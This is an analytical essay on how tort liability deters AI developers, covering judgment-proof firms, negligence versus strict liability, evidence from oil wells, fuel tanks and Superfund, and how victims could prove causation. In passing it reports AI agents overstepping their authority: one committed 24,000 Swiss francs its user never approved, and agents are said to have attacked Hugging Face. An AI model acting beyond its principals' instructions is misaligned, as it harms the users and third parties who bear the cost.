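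Stremitzer and Tabbach report that courts are often more generous than this, and award full damages when they cannot rule out carelessness as the cause. They would prefer to make the developer pay a share of the harm equal to the probability that its carelessness caused it. For a developer close to insolvency, this preserves the advantage of a negligence rule. If the harm were $10 billion and the probability were one half, the developer would owe $5 billion. That would still take everything from a developer with $100 million, so its expected loss would be the same as under full damages.

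Carelessness is also hard to prove. If victims won only half of their cases against careless developers, a developer would again need $200 million before the safeguard was worth buying, even if courts ignored the problem of causation. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* also assumes that care takes effort but does not reduce the developer's assets. If care costs money, an insolvent developer effectively bears only part of that cost, because victims cannot take money it has already spent. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can then produce more care than negligence. In the example here, the effect is tiny, reducing the assets needed under strict liability from $200 million to $199 million.

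### Precautions that limit the damage

Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for precautions that make an accident smaller. In his main example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. A strictly liable developer would lose everything in either accident, so it would choose the more profitable release.

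Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan reach the same conclusion for strict liability in general. They compare precautions that prevent accidents with those, such as lifeboats, that only reduce the harm. A shipowner who would go bankrupt even after a small disaster has no financial reason to buy lifeboats.

A negligence rule would help here, even if the developer had to pay only for the harm its carelessness added. The more dangerous release adds $4 trillion of harm, which exceeds the developer's $900 billion. If courts regarded the safer release as reasonable care, choosing it would save the developer $9 billion in expected damages.

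For AI, precautions of this kind might include limiting how many computer systems an agent can reach, or releasing a model to a few customers first. When a developer is near insolvency, negligence liability gives it a more dependable incentive to take these precautions than to do extra testing that only makes an accident less likely.

### Large companies cannot pay for everything either

The largest developers would also be judgment-proof after a sufficiently bad catastrophe. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and argues that no AI company could cover damages on that scale. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot give a company enough financial reason to avoid harms greater than its capitalisation.

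But a large company still has much more to lose. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could halve a 1% risk of causing $16 trillion in harm. Society would gain if doing so cost less than $80 billion. Under strict liability, the company would be willing to pay up to $5 billion, which would buy a lot of testing and security. The developer with $20 million would still pay no more than $100,000.

A large developer could pay more of the damages for an extreme harm than a small one, but neither could pay in full. If an accident caused a few hundred million dollars in damages, a large company could pay the full amount, while a small developer could not.

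### Why lawyers look for richer defendants

A poor developer may keep even the little it has, because lawyers may decline to sue it. American injury lawyers often work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client collects, so they earn nothing if the client loses or the defendant cannot pay.

Suppose a law firm would spend $1 million preparing a difficult AI case, has an even chance of winning, and would take a third of any award. If the developer has $2 million, the firm's expected fee is at most about $333,000. The firm would need a defendant with at least $6 million to break even, and more if the developer's legal bills used up some of the money. A developer with less can reasonably expect that no firm working for a contingency fee will sue it. It would then have no damages to fear, although Shavell's model assumes that it would lose everything.

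Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call a defendant that victims never bring to court a disappearing defendant. They treat this problem separately from insolvency because it reduces expected damages by a proportion, whereas insolvency caps them. Both problems can apply to the same developer. If victims sued in only half of cases, the developer in the $10 billion example would need $400 million before it bought the safeguard under strict liability, and $200 million under the simplest version of negligence.

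When a developer cannot pay, lawyers look for a richer defendant who was also involved. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff sued Google as well as the start-up that made the chatbot. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge let the claims against Google continue, partly because of allegations that Google had given the start-up access to its cloud computing infrastructure.

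Victims of a small developer could seek compensation from a company it deals with, such as a cloud company, the developer of the original model or a large business customer. Companies that expect to pay have a reason to check a small developer before dealing with it. Shavell notes that extending liability in this way reduces risk to the extent that the other party has money at stake and can control the person creating the danger. A cloud company can cancel an account, but it may know little about what its customer is training. Nobody has this kind of control over a person who downloads a model and modifies it at home.

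State attorneys general do not depend on a share of the winnings, so they could still sue a developer that private lawyers ignored. They might seek a court order to stop a dangerous practice even if there was little money to recover, but they have limited staff.

### What the owners could lose

A company's owners may have more at stake than its victims could collect. The start-up in the earlier examples has raised $300 million. If investors now value it at $2 billion, most of that value depends on its staff, customers and prospects, which a court could not sell for close to full price. But a catastrophe could destroy all of it. Halving a 1% chance of losing $2 billion is worth $10 million to the owners, compared with $1.5 million if they considered only the $300 million in cash.

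Much of this value would vanish after a catastrophe even if nobody sued, because customers would leave and investors would refuse to provide more money. Lawsuits can add to the loss by revealing what the company knew, and the company may fear that exposure more than having to pay.

The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when a company is failing. A start-up with three months of cash left and no new investors has very little value to protect. A hurried release may be its best chance of survival, and if the release goes badly, the owners lose a company that was about to close anyway.

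### When individuals have to pay

The owners of a corporation normally have limited liability: they can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts from their own savings. This protects them only as shareholders, so engineers, directors and founders can still be liable for wrongs they commit themselves.

An opinion from the Florida District Court of Appeal (1989) discusses a complaint that a corporate officer carelessly rented out defective equipment. Under the opinion, an officer can be held liable only if the company owed the injured person a duty, the company delegated that duty to the officer, and the officer breached it through personal fault. An officer's job title alone does not create liability.

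Delaware courts similarly do not hold an officer liable just for knowing about someone else's wrongdoing, but an officer who encourages or directs it can be liable, according to Morris James' *Superior Court Explains When Officer Is Liable For Tort*. A safety engineer who objected to a release would be in a much stronger position than the chief executive who ordered it.

The founders of one AI start-up have already faced lawsuits themselves. The judge in *Garcia* kept Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of Character Technologies, in the case because of their personal involvement with the product, according to the Tech Justice Law Project. The Kentucky Attorney General has also named both founders as defendants in a suit against the company.

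Personal liability would add little to the compensation for a $10 billion catastrophe, but it could have a disproportionate effect on decisions. For an engineer with $1 million in savings, halving a 1% risk of losing them to a lawsuit is worth $5,000. The safeguard costs far more than that, but the company would pay for it, and the engineer may only have to sit through an awkward meeting to ask for it.

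Companies often promise to pay damages on behalf of their staff, which reduces the staff's fear of personal liability. The promise is worth least after a catastrophe, when the company is probably insolvent. Staff who understood this would have a reason to press for better precautions, though they might also leave for a job with less legal risk.

### Piercing the corporate veil

Courts occasionally make shareholders, whether people or parent companies, pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Owning shares is not enough to make a shareholder liable in this way. In a case summarised by the New York Appellate Digest, the lower court asked whether the individual defendants had completely dominated the corporation in the transaction at issue, and found no basis for piercing the veil. The appeal court held that the defendants could still be liable for a wrong they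 had taken part in and benefited from.

Veil piercing could matter if a large developer put a dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets. The parent would have the money and the power to make the project safer. Veil piercing is less useful against an independent start-up with many investors, because no single investor is likely to dominate the company.

Founders do not have to give a new company enough money to cover its risks. Shavell observed in 1986 that modern state laws typically set no minimum amount of capital. Some states had required $200 to $1,000 but were starting to drop the rule. Owners have less freedom to empty a company after an accident than to underfund it at the start. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that in most states, former shareholders of a dissolved corporation remain liable for its debts for a short time.

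### Criminal law

Prison is a threat even to people with no money, and Shavell lists criminal liability as a possible remedy for the judgment-proof problem. He warns, however, that criminal penalties are expensive for society to impose.

Criminal penalties are also poorly suited to deterring ordinary carelessness. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and serious offences usually require intent, recklessness or a very bad lapse of care. A developer who skipped a sensible test would therefore have much less reason to fear prosecution than one who knowingly helped a poisoner, even though skipping the test could cause just as much harm.

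### What the four developers would spend

Suppose each of the four imaginary developers has a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The table shows the most each would pay for a safeguard that halved the risk, if it cared only about paying damages. All the asset figures except the start-up's are assumptions. The negligence figures assume that courts treat the safeguard as reasonable care, enforce that standard perfectly and make a careless developer pay after any accident.

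| Developer | Assets at risk | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 | $25 | $50 |
| Biology company | $20 million | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Start-up | $300 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| University that runs the laboratory | $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million |

Society would gain from spending up to $50 million in every case.

The start-up would buy the $1 million safeguard under either rule while it still had its full $300 million. Once it had spent half of that on computing and salaries, it would buy the safeguard only under negligence. With less than $100 million left, it would not buy the safeguard under either rule, although its model would be as dangerous as before. Its owners might still insist on the safeguard to protect the value of their shares, unless the company was close to failure.

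For the biology company, the threat of damages would justify some inexpensive checks on customers but not the $1 million safeguard. Its reputation may matter more, because it sells to a small number of drug makers who might stop buying if they learned that it had supplied a criminal. Its founders could also lose their own savings if they had personally approved a reckless sale. The company's $20 million is just enough to attract a plaintiff's lawyer, but it would cover only a tiny part of the damages from a catastrophe.

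The university laboratory may have the strongest financial incentive to take care, even though it earns nothing from its model, because the university has a lot to lose if a court holds it liable for its researchers' carelessness. This will change the laboratory's behaviour only if the university knows about the release and can review it. Any immunity a public university has would remove much of the incentive. By contrast, a small non-profit institute with $2 million has no wealthy parent, and a lawyer working for a share of the winnings would probably turn down a case against it.

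The individual who removed a model's refusals has almost no financial reason to be careful. Even the $50 in the table is too high, because it applies only if the victims can identify the person behind the pseudonym and somebody pays for the lawsuit. The pseudonym also protects the person's reputation, and the person has no company whose value could fall. The remaining deterrent is the fear of prosecution, which also depends on somebody identifying who posted the model.

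## What have lawsuits done to small firms in other hazardous industries?

Small firms in several older industries can also do more damage than they can pay for. A filling station's tank can leak into a town's drinking water, and a tiny oil company can abandon a leaking well. Economists have used these industries to test whether the judgment-proof problem changes what firms do. Most of their studies compare firms' behaviour before and after a change in who would have to pay for the damage, and few follow individual lawsuits.

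### Handing dangerous work to small companies

Some workplace chemicals cause disease many years after exposure. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that this delay gives companies many ways to avoid paying. A large manufacturer can hand its dangerous production step to a separate small company. If the workers fall ill twenty years later, they can sue the small company, but it may have few assets or no longer exist.

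Changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s made this manoeuvre more attractive. In a book chapter of the same title, Ringleb and Wiggins link those changes to substantial shifts in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. The evidence is suggestive but depends heavily on timing. The United States also created its federal workplace safety and environmental agencies in 1970, so some of the small firms may have appeared because inspectors were less likely to visit them.

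*Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2010) describes how some companies instead responded to large liability risks by expanding. The response varied with how much stock the managers held and with other features of corporate governance. The threat of large damages therefore does not always push hazards into smaller firms, and a company that grows leaves more for victims to claim.

Oil wells allow a closer test because researchers can follow each well from one operator to the next. An operator has to plug a well at the end of its life because an unplugged well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). An operator can avoid that cost by selling the well to a firm that will go bankrupt before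 plugging it.

*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. About 8% of wells changed operator in a typical year. Low-revenue wells changed hands more often, and their buyers tended to be smaller than the sellers. Five years after a transfer, non-producing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that had stayed with the same operator. The gap was roughly 9 points between wells that large firms had sold to small ones and wells that large firms had kept.

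Part of this pattern is innocent, because small operators often have lower running costs and can keep a poor well going for longer. NBER reports that wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production. This explanation is weaker for wells that had already stopped producing.

Large companies can also separate themselves from hazards by moving them into subsidiaries instead of selling them. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions. The extra layers may have encouraged pollution, but companies with dirtier plants also have more reason to add layers.

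### When parent companies gained protection

A 1998 Supreme Court ruling provides better evidence about cause. The federal Superfund law makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up, and the average clean-up of a priority site costs $43 million. Before the ruling, if a subsidiary could not pay, courts in some regions held its parent company liable if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Courts in other regions held the parent liable only when there were grounds for piercing the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so parents had to pay only if they had run the polluting site themselves or if a court pierced the veil.

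The ruling therefore gave parent companies new protection in some regions and changed little in the others. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003. Their data cover 6,953 parents with an average of 2.8 plants each. They controlled for changes that affected all of a parent's plants, or all plants using a particular chemical, in a given year.

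Plants whose parent companies had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. Their output and employment barely changed, but their investment in cleaner production, such as better equipment, fell by 15–17%.

Other details fit the judgment-proof explanation. The increase came from subsidiaries with below-median credit scores, whose parents were most likely to be left with a subsidiary's unpaid bill under the old rule. Plants with no parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, did not pollute more. Akey and Appel warn that the plants in their subgroups differed in other ways, so the comparison by credit score is less reliable than the main result. The study also relies on the plants' own emissions reports, though plants risked penalties for false reports.

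The increase was 5–9% even though other federal rules still controlled how working plants disposed of waste. *Bestfoods* removed only one reason for care, the risk to the parent's money. The study cannot show how much a company with neither a parent nor a regulator would pollute.

Even a large polluter may not pay in full. Akey and Appel note that the Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of each claim.

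### Texas makes every driller post a bond

The most useful evidence on small independent firms comes from Texas. In 2001 the state legislature voted to require all oil and gas producers, rather than only some, to post a bond or similar security. A bond is an outside company's guarantee to pay the state if the producer fails to plug its wells. The rule took effect in March 2002, and each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence.

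Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to measure how small drillers had behaved while bankruptcy protected them. A fifth of the producers had annual revenue below about $27,000, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million, according to the paper's online appendix.

The new requirement drove many of the smallest firms out of business but had almost no effect on the largest. The table shows the share of established producers that left the industry each year, with years running from March to February.

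| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the change and about 3 a month after it. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter, mainly among small firms. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the drillers with the worst environmental records left the market, and larger firms that followed the rules took over much of their production. Boomhower found that 15.6% of leases held by the smallest three-fifths of producers changed hands in the year of the change, compared with 9.0% in adjacent years.

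The number of blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69% per active drilling rig. This is the least certain result, because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies. The estimated fall was 51% when he used Louisiana, which did not make the change, as a comparison. The Louisiana records are less detailed and cover fewer firms, but they make it unlikely that a national trend explains the improvement in Texas.

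Small drillers in Texas were already liable for environmental damage before 2002, but they could avoid paying by going bankrupt. The bond requirement made that harder. The fall in abandoned wells therefore roughly measures how much carelessness the threat of liability had failed to prevent.

The bonds were far too small to cover the full cost of plugging wells. An operator with up to ten wells had to provide only $25,000, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. Plugging ten wells would cost $200,000 at $20,000 each, the low end of NBER's typical range. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds fell short of the average plugging cost in 11 of the 13 states it examined. Mother Jones reported in December 2025 that Texas still had more than 10,000 orphan wells, which have no known owner who could be made to clean them up.

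The Texas bond probably worked more by making insurers examine drillers first than by setting money aside. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set their prices based on a firm's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. A careless firm with no money therefore faced a high price immediately, rather than a lawsuit years later that it could ignore.

### Fuel tanks and the price of insurance

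Underground fuel tanks show what happens when the price of coverage depends on the risk. Old steel tanks corrode, and a serious leak can cost more to clean up than a small filling station will ever earn. In the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to prove they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds to cover these costs, typically for a flat fee of about $100 per tank per year, whether the tank was new or rusting.

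Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners in the state had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's switch.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Reduction |
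|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because new federal standards required better tanks. But they fell further in Michigan than in Illinois, by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks and about $400 million less in clean-up costs.

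Private insurers gave owners a reason to act before a leak. One insurer charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks could save a station about $3,300 a year in premiums. Yin and colleagues attribute about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois to stations that stayed open throughout, and the other half to stations that eventually closed, which in Michigan had been especially prone to leaks. The overall closure rate was almost the same in both states.

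This result depends on a single state's change of policy. Michigan also had older tanks and more leaks to begin with, so it had more room to improve. Installation dates were missing for more than half the tanks in Illinois and Indiana, though this affects the explanation more than the count of leaks. Privately insured owners might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues doubt this because owners faced fines of $11,000 a day for not reporting a leak, and buyers usually test the soil before buying a site.

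Congress left victims' right to sue unchanged when it introduced the financial requirements. According to Yin and colleagues, Congress had effectively concluded that lawsuits alone would cost too much and that bankruptcy would weaken their effect. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) similarly argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small tank owners can declare bankruptcy to escape fines imposed after a leak.

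### Where the threat of a lawsuit works better

Liability seems to make some defendants more careful. The law professor Gary Schwartz reviewed the evidence in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (1994) and concluded that tort law deters a moderate amount of carelessness, though less than economic models predict. Akey and Appel cite two 2002 studies on pollution. Alberini and Austin found fewer environmental accidents under strict liability, and Stafford found better compliance with regulations.

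The findings are weaker in medicine, even though patients sue doctors regularly. Most of the studies reviewed in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. Work by Shapira and Zingales (2017), as described by Akey and Appel, suggests that companies sometimes cause harm through pollution even when they understand their liability for it.

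Liability is most likely to deter carelessness where accidents are frequent and the defendant can pay for them. Suppose a hospital loses ten claims a year at $500,000 each. It can afford the $5 million annual bill, and within a few years it can see whether a new safety procedure has reduced it. Suppose instead that an AI developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, twice what the hospital pays. But the developer will almost certainly see no catastrophe this year, however careless it is, and it could not pay for one if it happened.

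### How far the evidence applies to AI

Transferring a hazardous activity to a smaller company would be easier in AI than in manufacturing or oil. A large developer could give a start-up a copy of a model and a few engineers, without selling a factory or transferring a drilling lease. The advantage of closing before claims arrive would vary. An AI agent could cause a disastrous cyberattack within days of its release, while the company responsible still had money. An open-weight model could remain in use for years, and its developer might have closed long before somebody used it to kill.

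The *Bestfoods* evidence applies best to a risky AI project inside a subsidiary of a rich company, where it is a good reason to keep the parent exposed to claims. It applies poorly to the start-up and the biology company, because neither has a parent. Plant managers can also measure and adjust routine pollution, so a 5–9% change in emissions cannot be converted into a change in the chance of a rare disaster.

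The Texas drillers resemble small AI developers more closely, because many were independent firms with little to lose. But Texas had more control over them than any government has over most AI developers, because every driller needed an annual licence and could not move its wells out of the state. Someone training a model below the coverage thresholds usually needs no licence and can rent computers in another country or publish under a pseudonym.

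The benefit of driving out careless firms would also depend on timing. When a Texas driller left the industry, a larger company could take over its wells and eventually plug them, but nobody can take control of the copies of an open-weight model that strangers have already downloaded. A financial requirement could therefore prevent harm from such a model only if it applied before release. The requirement might also stop a harmless developer that could not afford it, such as the small non-profit institute.

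Insurers would find it much harder to price coverage for AI models than for fuel tanks. Michigan's tanks produced roughly 1,600 leaks a year in the early 1990s, enough to show which designs failed and at what age. An insurer covering 100 AI developers, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, would expect one catastrophe every ten years on average. It could go decades without learning which precautions worked. Smaller incidents would give it more data, but a model that often makes minor errors is not necessarily the one most likely to help somebody build a weapon.

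None of these studies covers anyone like the individual who retrains a model at home. The drillers and tank owners were identifiable businesses with fixed sites and something to lose if they could not get insurance. A person who posts a model for free has no business to close, and higher premiums won't affect them if they never seek insurance.

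## Could victims prove that a particular model caused a catastrophe?

When petrol from a filling station's tank gets into a town's water, investigators usually know where to dig. An AI model has no fixed site, and thousands of people may hold copies of it. To win a negligence claim against its developer, victims may have to prove four separate facts:

- whoever did the damage used AI;
- the AI was the defendant's model and not somebody else's;
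- the harm would not have happened without that model;
- the harm would not have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care.

Strict liability removes only the need to prove negligence, so victims must still prove causation. Under the usual American test, which Open Casebook's *Causation* reproduces from the Restatement (Third), conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it.

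### Finding out which model it was

The dead patient's family in the hospital example would have the easiest time proving causation. The start-up runs its model on computers it controls, so its logs probably record the customer's instructions and the commands the model sent to the hospital's network. The family could ask the court to make the start-up hand over those logs.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes making an AI agent's logs the main evidence in lawsuits over its actions. In one of the paper's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. A log would show where the agent went beyond his instructions. Yao also proposes that reasonable care should include keeping logs that investigators can use.

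Even a company with full access to its own systems may need time to work out what happened, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Victims have much less evidence when a poisoner runs an open-weight model at home. If the police seize the laptop, they may find the model and a record of the conversations, but if the poisoner has wiped it or escapes, the victims may be unable to show that AI played any part. The poison itself would not normally be evidence of what software its maker had used.

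A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that a detector can recognise later. Watermarks work best when the developer itself runs the model, because someone who has downloaded the weights can often switch the watermark off. Rewording the text also weakens it. Developers can also train a model to give a distinctive reply to a secret prompt, which may help them recognise a derivative model. But they need access to the suspect model to try the prompt, and further training may remove the reply.

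*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes mapping the causal links between people, companies and AI systems so that a court can divide blame among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. It applies this method to examples such as a self-driving car collision and a price-fixing cartel. The method could help a court that already knows who was involved, but it would not identify which model was used if the laptop that ran it were missing.

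In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a 2024 summary of his proposals, Weil expects many AI harms to be traceable to a specific system, unlike harms from greenhouse gases. That seems right for hosted models, but is too optimistic for open-weight models that criminals use in private.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Suppose the police find a laptop showing that a group used the university laboratory's model to plan an attack. Experts agree that such an attack would succeed 4% of the time without the model and 6% with it. If the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, four of every six attacks that succeed with its help would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference is one third. The victims recover nothing, because they have to show that the model more likely than not made the difference.

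If the model instead raised the success rate to 10%, it would have made the difference in six out of ten successful attacks. The probability that it caused the victims' harm would then be 60%, and they would recover in full. In general, an ordinary claim can succeed only if the model more than doubled the attack's chance of success.

Proportional liability, which Stremitzer and Tabbach favour, would instead award a share of the damages equal to that chance. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, notes that legal scholars have proposed such rules for years. If the attack did $900 million of harm, the two rules would give these results:

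| Success rate with the model | Chance that it made the difference | Ordinary award | Proportional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | One third | Nothing | $300 million |
| 10% | 60% | $900 million | $540 million |

Proportional liability also gives a more accurate incentive to a developer that can pay damages. Raising the success rate from 4% to 6% adds $18 million of expected harm to each attempted attack. The developer expects to pay nothing for this under the ordinary rule, but under the proportional rule it has a 6% chance of paying $300 million, for an expected payment of $18 million. If the model instead raises the success rate to 10%, it adds $54 million of expected harm. The developer would then pay an average of $90 million under the ordinary rule and $54 million under the proportional rule.

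A court would not have such precise percentages, because nobody has observed a hundred similar attacks. Researchers can compare volunteers who have a model with volunteers who have only the internet, but they have to substitute harmless tasks for an attack, and real attackers may be more skilled than the volunteers. Each side would find experts to support its estimate. A small disagreement around 50% could decide whether the developer owed $900 million or nothing under the ordinary rule, but would change the award by only a few per cent under the proportional rule.

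American courts seldom award damages this way. Rostron's examples include patients who had less than a 50% chance of surviving before a doctor carelessly misdiagnosed them.

The laboratory might also argue that the attackers would otherwise have used another model. If four equally capable open-weight models were available, then on a literal reading of the but-for test, none of the developers caused the harm, because the attackers could have used one of the other three. The Restatement has a separate rule for overlapping causes, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. That rule may not apply here, because both fires were actually burning, and the attackers never used the other three models.

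A court might well refuse to let every developer escape liability by arguing that another available model could have done the same thing. If it accepted the argument, developers below the coverage thresholds would benefit most, since they are seldom the first to reach a general capability. The biology company could not use the argument if no other available model could design the same pathogen.

### Would more care have prevented it?

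In a negligence case, the victims must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. Suppose the attack would succeed 10% of the time with the laboratory's model as released, but 7% of the time if the laboratory had tested the model and removed its most dangerous abilities. Without the model, 60% of the successful attacks would have failed, but only 30% would have failed if the laboratory had taken those precautions. The victims would therefore win under strict liability but lose under negligence. A court that awarded damages in proportion to the effect of the carelessness would give them $270 million.

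Weil argues that many negligence claims against AI developers will fail because victims must prove that the developer's negligence caused their injury. As Ramakrishnan reports the argument, a victim who proves that a developer skipped some safety tests must still prove that the tests would have led it to withhold the model or make it safer, and that this would have prevented the injury. The model's inner workings are too opaque for anyone to trace that connection. Weil would therefore use strict liability.

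Ramakrishnan replies that courts handle cases about human error without knowing what happened in anyone's brain, and that they often accept weaker proof of causation when the defendant was plainly careless. His best example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals decision from the Second Circuit about a drug overdose.

Doctors carelessly prescribed Mrs Zuchowicz 1,600 milligrams a day of the drug Danocrine, twice the maximum dose. She took the overdose for a month, later developed a rare and fatal lung disease, and died. Hardly anyone had ever taken so much of the drug, so no statistics linked the overdose to the disease. The court considered separately whether the drug had caused her illness and whether the overdose had, because she might have fallen ill on a normal dose.

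To decide whether the drug caused the disease, the court relied on a lung specialist who had ruled out the other drugs known to cause it and found that the timing fitted. To decide whether the overdose was responsible, the court applied a more general rule. If an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. The defendant can then offer contrary evidence. For example, a driver without lights at night might show that there was a full moon. Abraham (2013) calls *Zuchowicz* the most "salient and provocative" decision of its type.

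If a laboratory never tested whether its model would help someone make a pathogen, this rule would let a jury infer that testing would have prevented the misuse, because such tests are meant to prevent it. The laboratory could answer with evidence that testing would only have reduced the attackers' success rate from 10% to 7%. The rule does not help victims who can't show which of four open-weight models the attackers used, because they must first prove that the defendant's model caused the harm.

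The heeding presumption is narrower. When a company fails to warn people of a danger, it is hard to prove that they would have listened, so some courts presume that they would. The hospital patient's family could use this to argue that the customer would have kept the start-up's model away from vital machines if the start-up had warned of the risk. The presumption would not help victims of a poisoner, who would have ignored a warning whether the model was an original or a derivative. A court might extend the presumption and assume that a developer would have acted on the results of tests it never ran. That would answer much of Weil's argument, but victims would still have to prove which model was involved.

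Courts can also be lenient about causation without a special rule. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back to search for a missing sailor, who had last been seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was gone. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court held the defendant liable for full damages. Ramakrishnan adds that juries normally decide carelessness and causation together in a single verdict, so strong proof of one can make up for weak proof of the other. He speculates that under strict liability, judges who hear less about a developer's carelessness might dismiss more cases for lack of causation.

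Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about opacity. The doctors in *Zuchowicz* could not fully explain how the lung disease develops either, and the family still won. But his answer depends on evidence of carelessness and a known defendant, which victims of a small developer may not have.

### When several models could have done it

The police might know that the attackers downloaded two carelessly released models, but not which one gave the crucial answer. The nearest precedent is *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and a shot hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. California's highest court made each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he had not caused it. The victims could make the same argument against both developers.

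Victims have a weaker argument when there are many suspects and they can sue only a few of them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered claims by women who blamed their tumours on DES, a drug their mothers had taken decades earlier to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and Judith Sindell could not find out which had supplied her mother. The court let her sue a group of companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share unless it proved it could not have made the drug her mother took. The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even though it probably had nothing to do with the injury.

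If a court applied market-share liability to four interchangeable open-weight models, it might measure market share by downloads. A laboratory whose model had 10% of the downloads would owe $10 million of a $100 million loss. But downloads are a poor measure of how much a model is used, because people also copy models from one another and repost them elsewhere.

Courts have limited market-share liability to "fungible" products. The sense of the word that Rostron considers essential is that the products all carry the same risk. He found only five kinds of product other than DES to which courts had applied market-share liability, including a petrol additive and asbestos brake pads. The fungibility requirement is an obstacle for victims because open-weight models differ in their abilities and safeguards, even if attackers could use any of them.

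A lawsuit against handgun makers shows how courts might treat such claims. A friend shot and permanently disabled Stephen Fox with a gun that was never found. A jury awarded Fox and his mother $4 million in total, and the trial court divided responsibility by share of the national handgun market. The three companies that had to pay owed only $522,000 between them, including $241,000 from Beretta, which had 6.03% of the market. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, rejected even this partial recovery. According to LexPlug's *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp*, the court held that handguns are not fungible and that their makers had not all behaved in the same way. AI developers could make both arguments, since some test their models thoroughly and others do not.

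Market-share liability also gives a small developer little reason to improve its own model. Suppose the four models together create a 1% chance of a $100 million attack, and the laboratory's model accounts for a tenth of that risk. With 10% of the downloads, the laboratory would expect to pay $100,000. Making its model half as risky would prevent $50,000 of expected harm, but the laboratory would still owe 10% of any damages, so its expected payment would fall by only $5,000.

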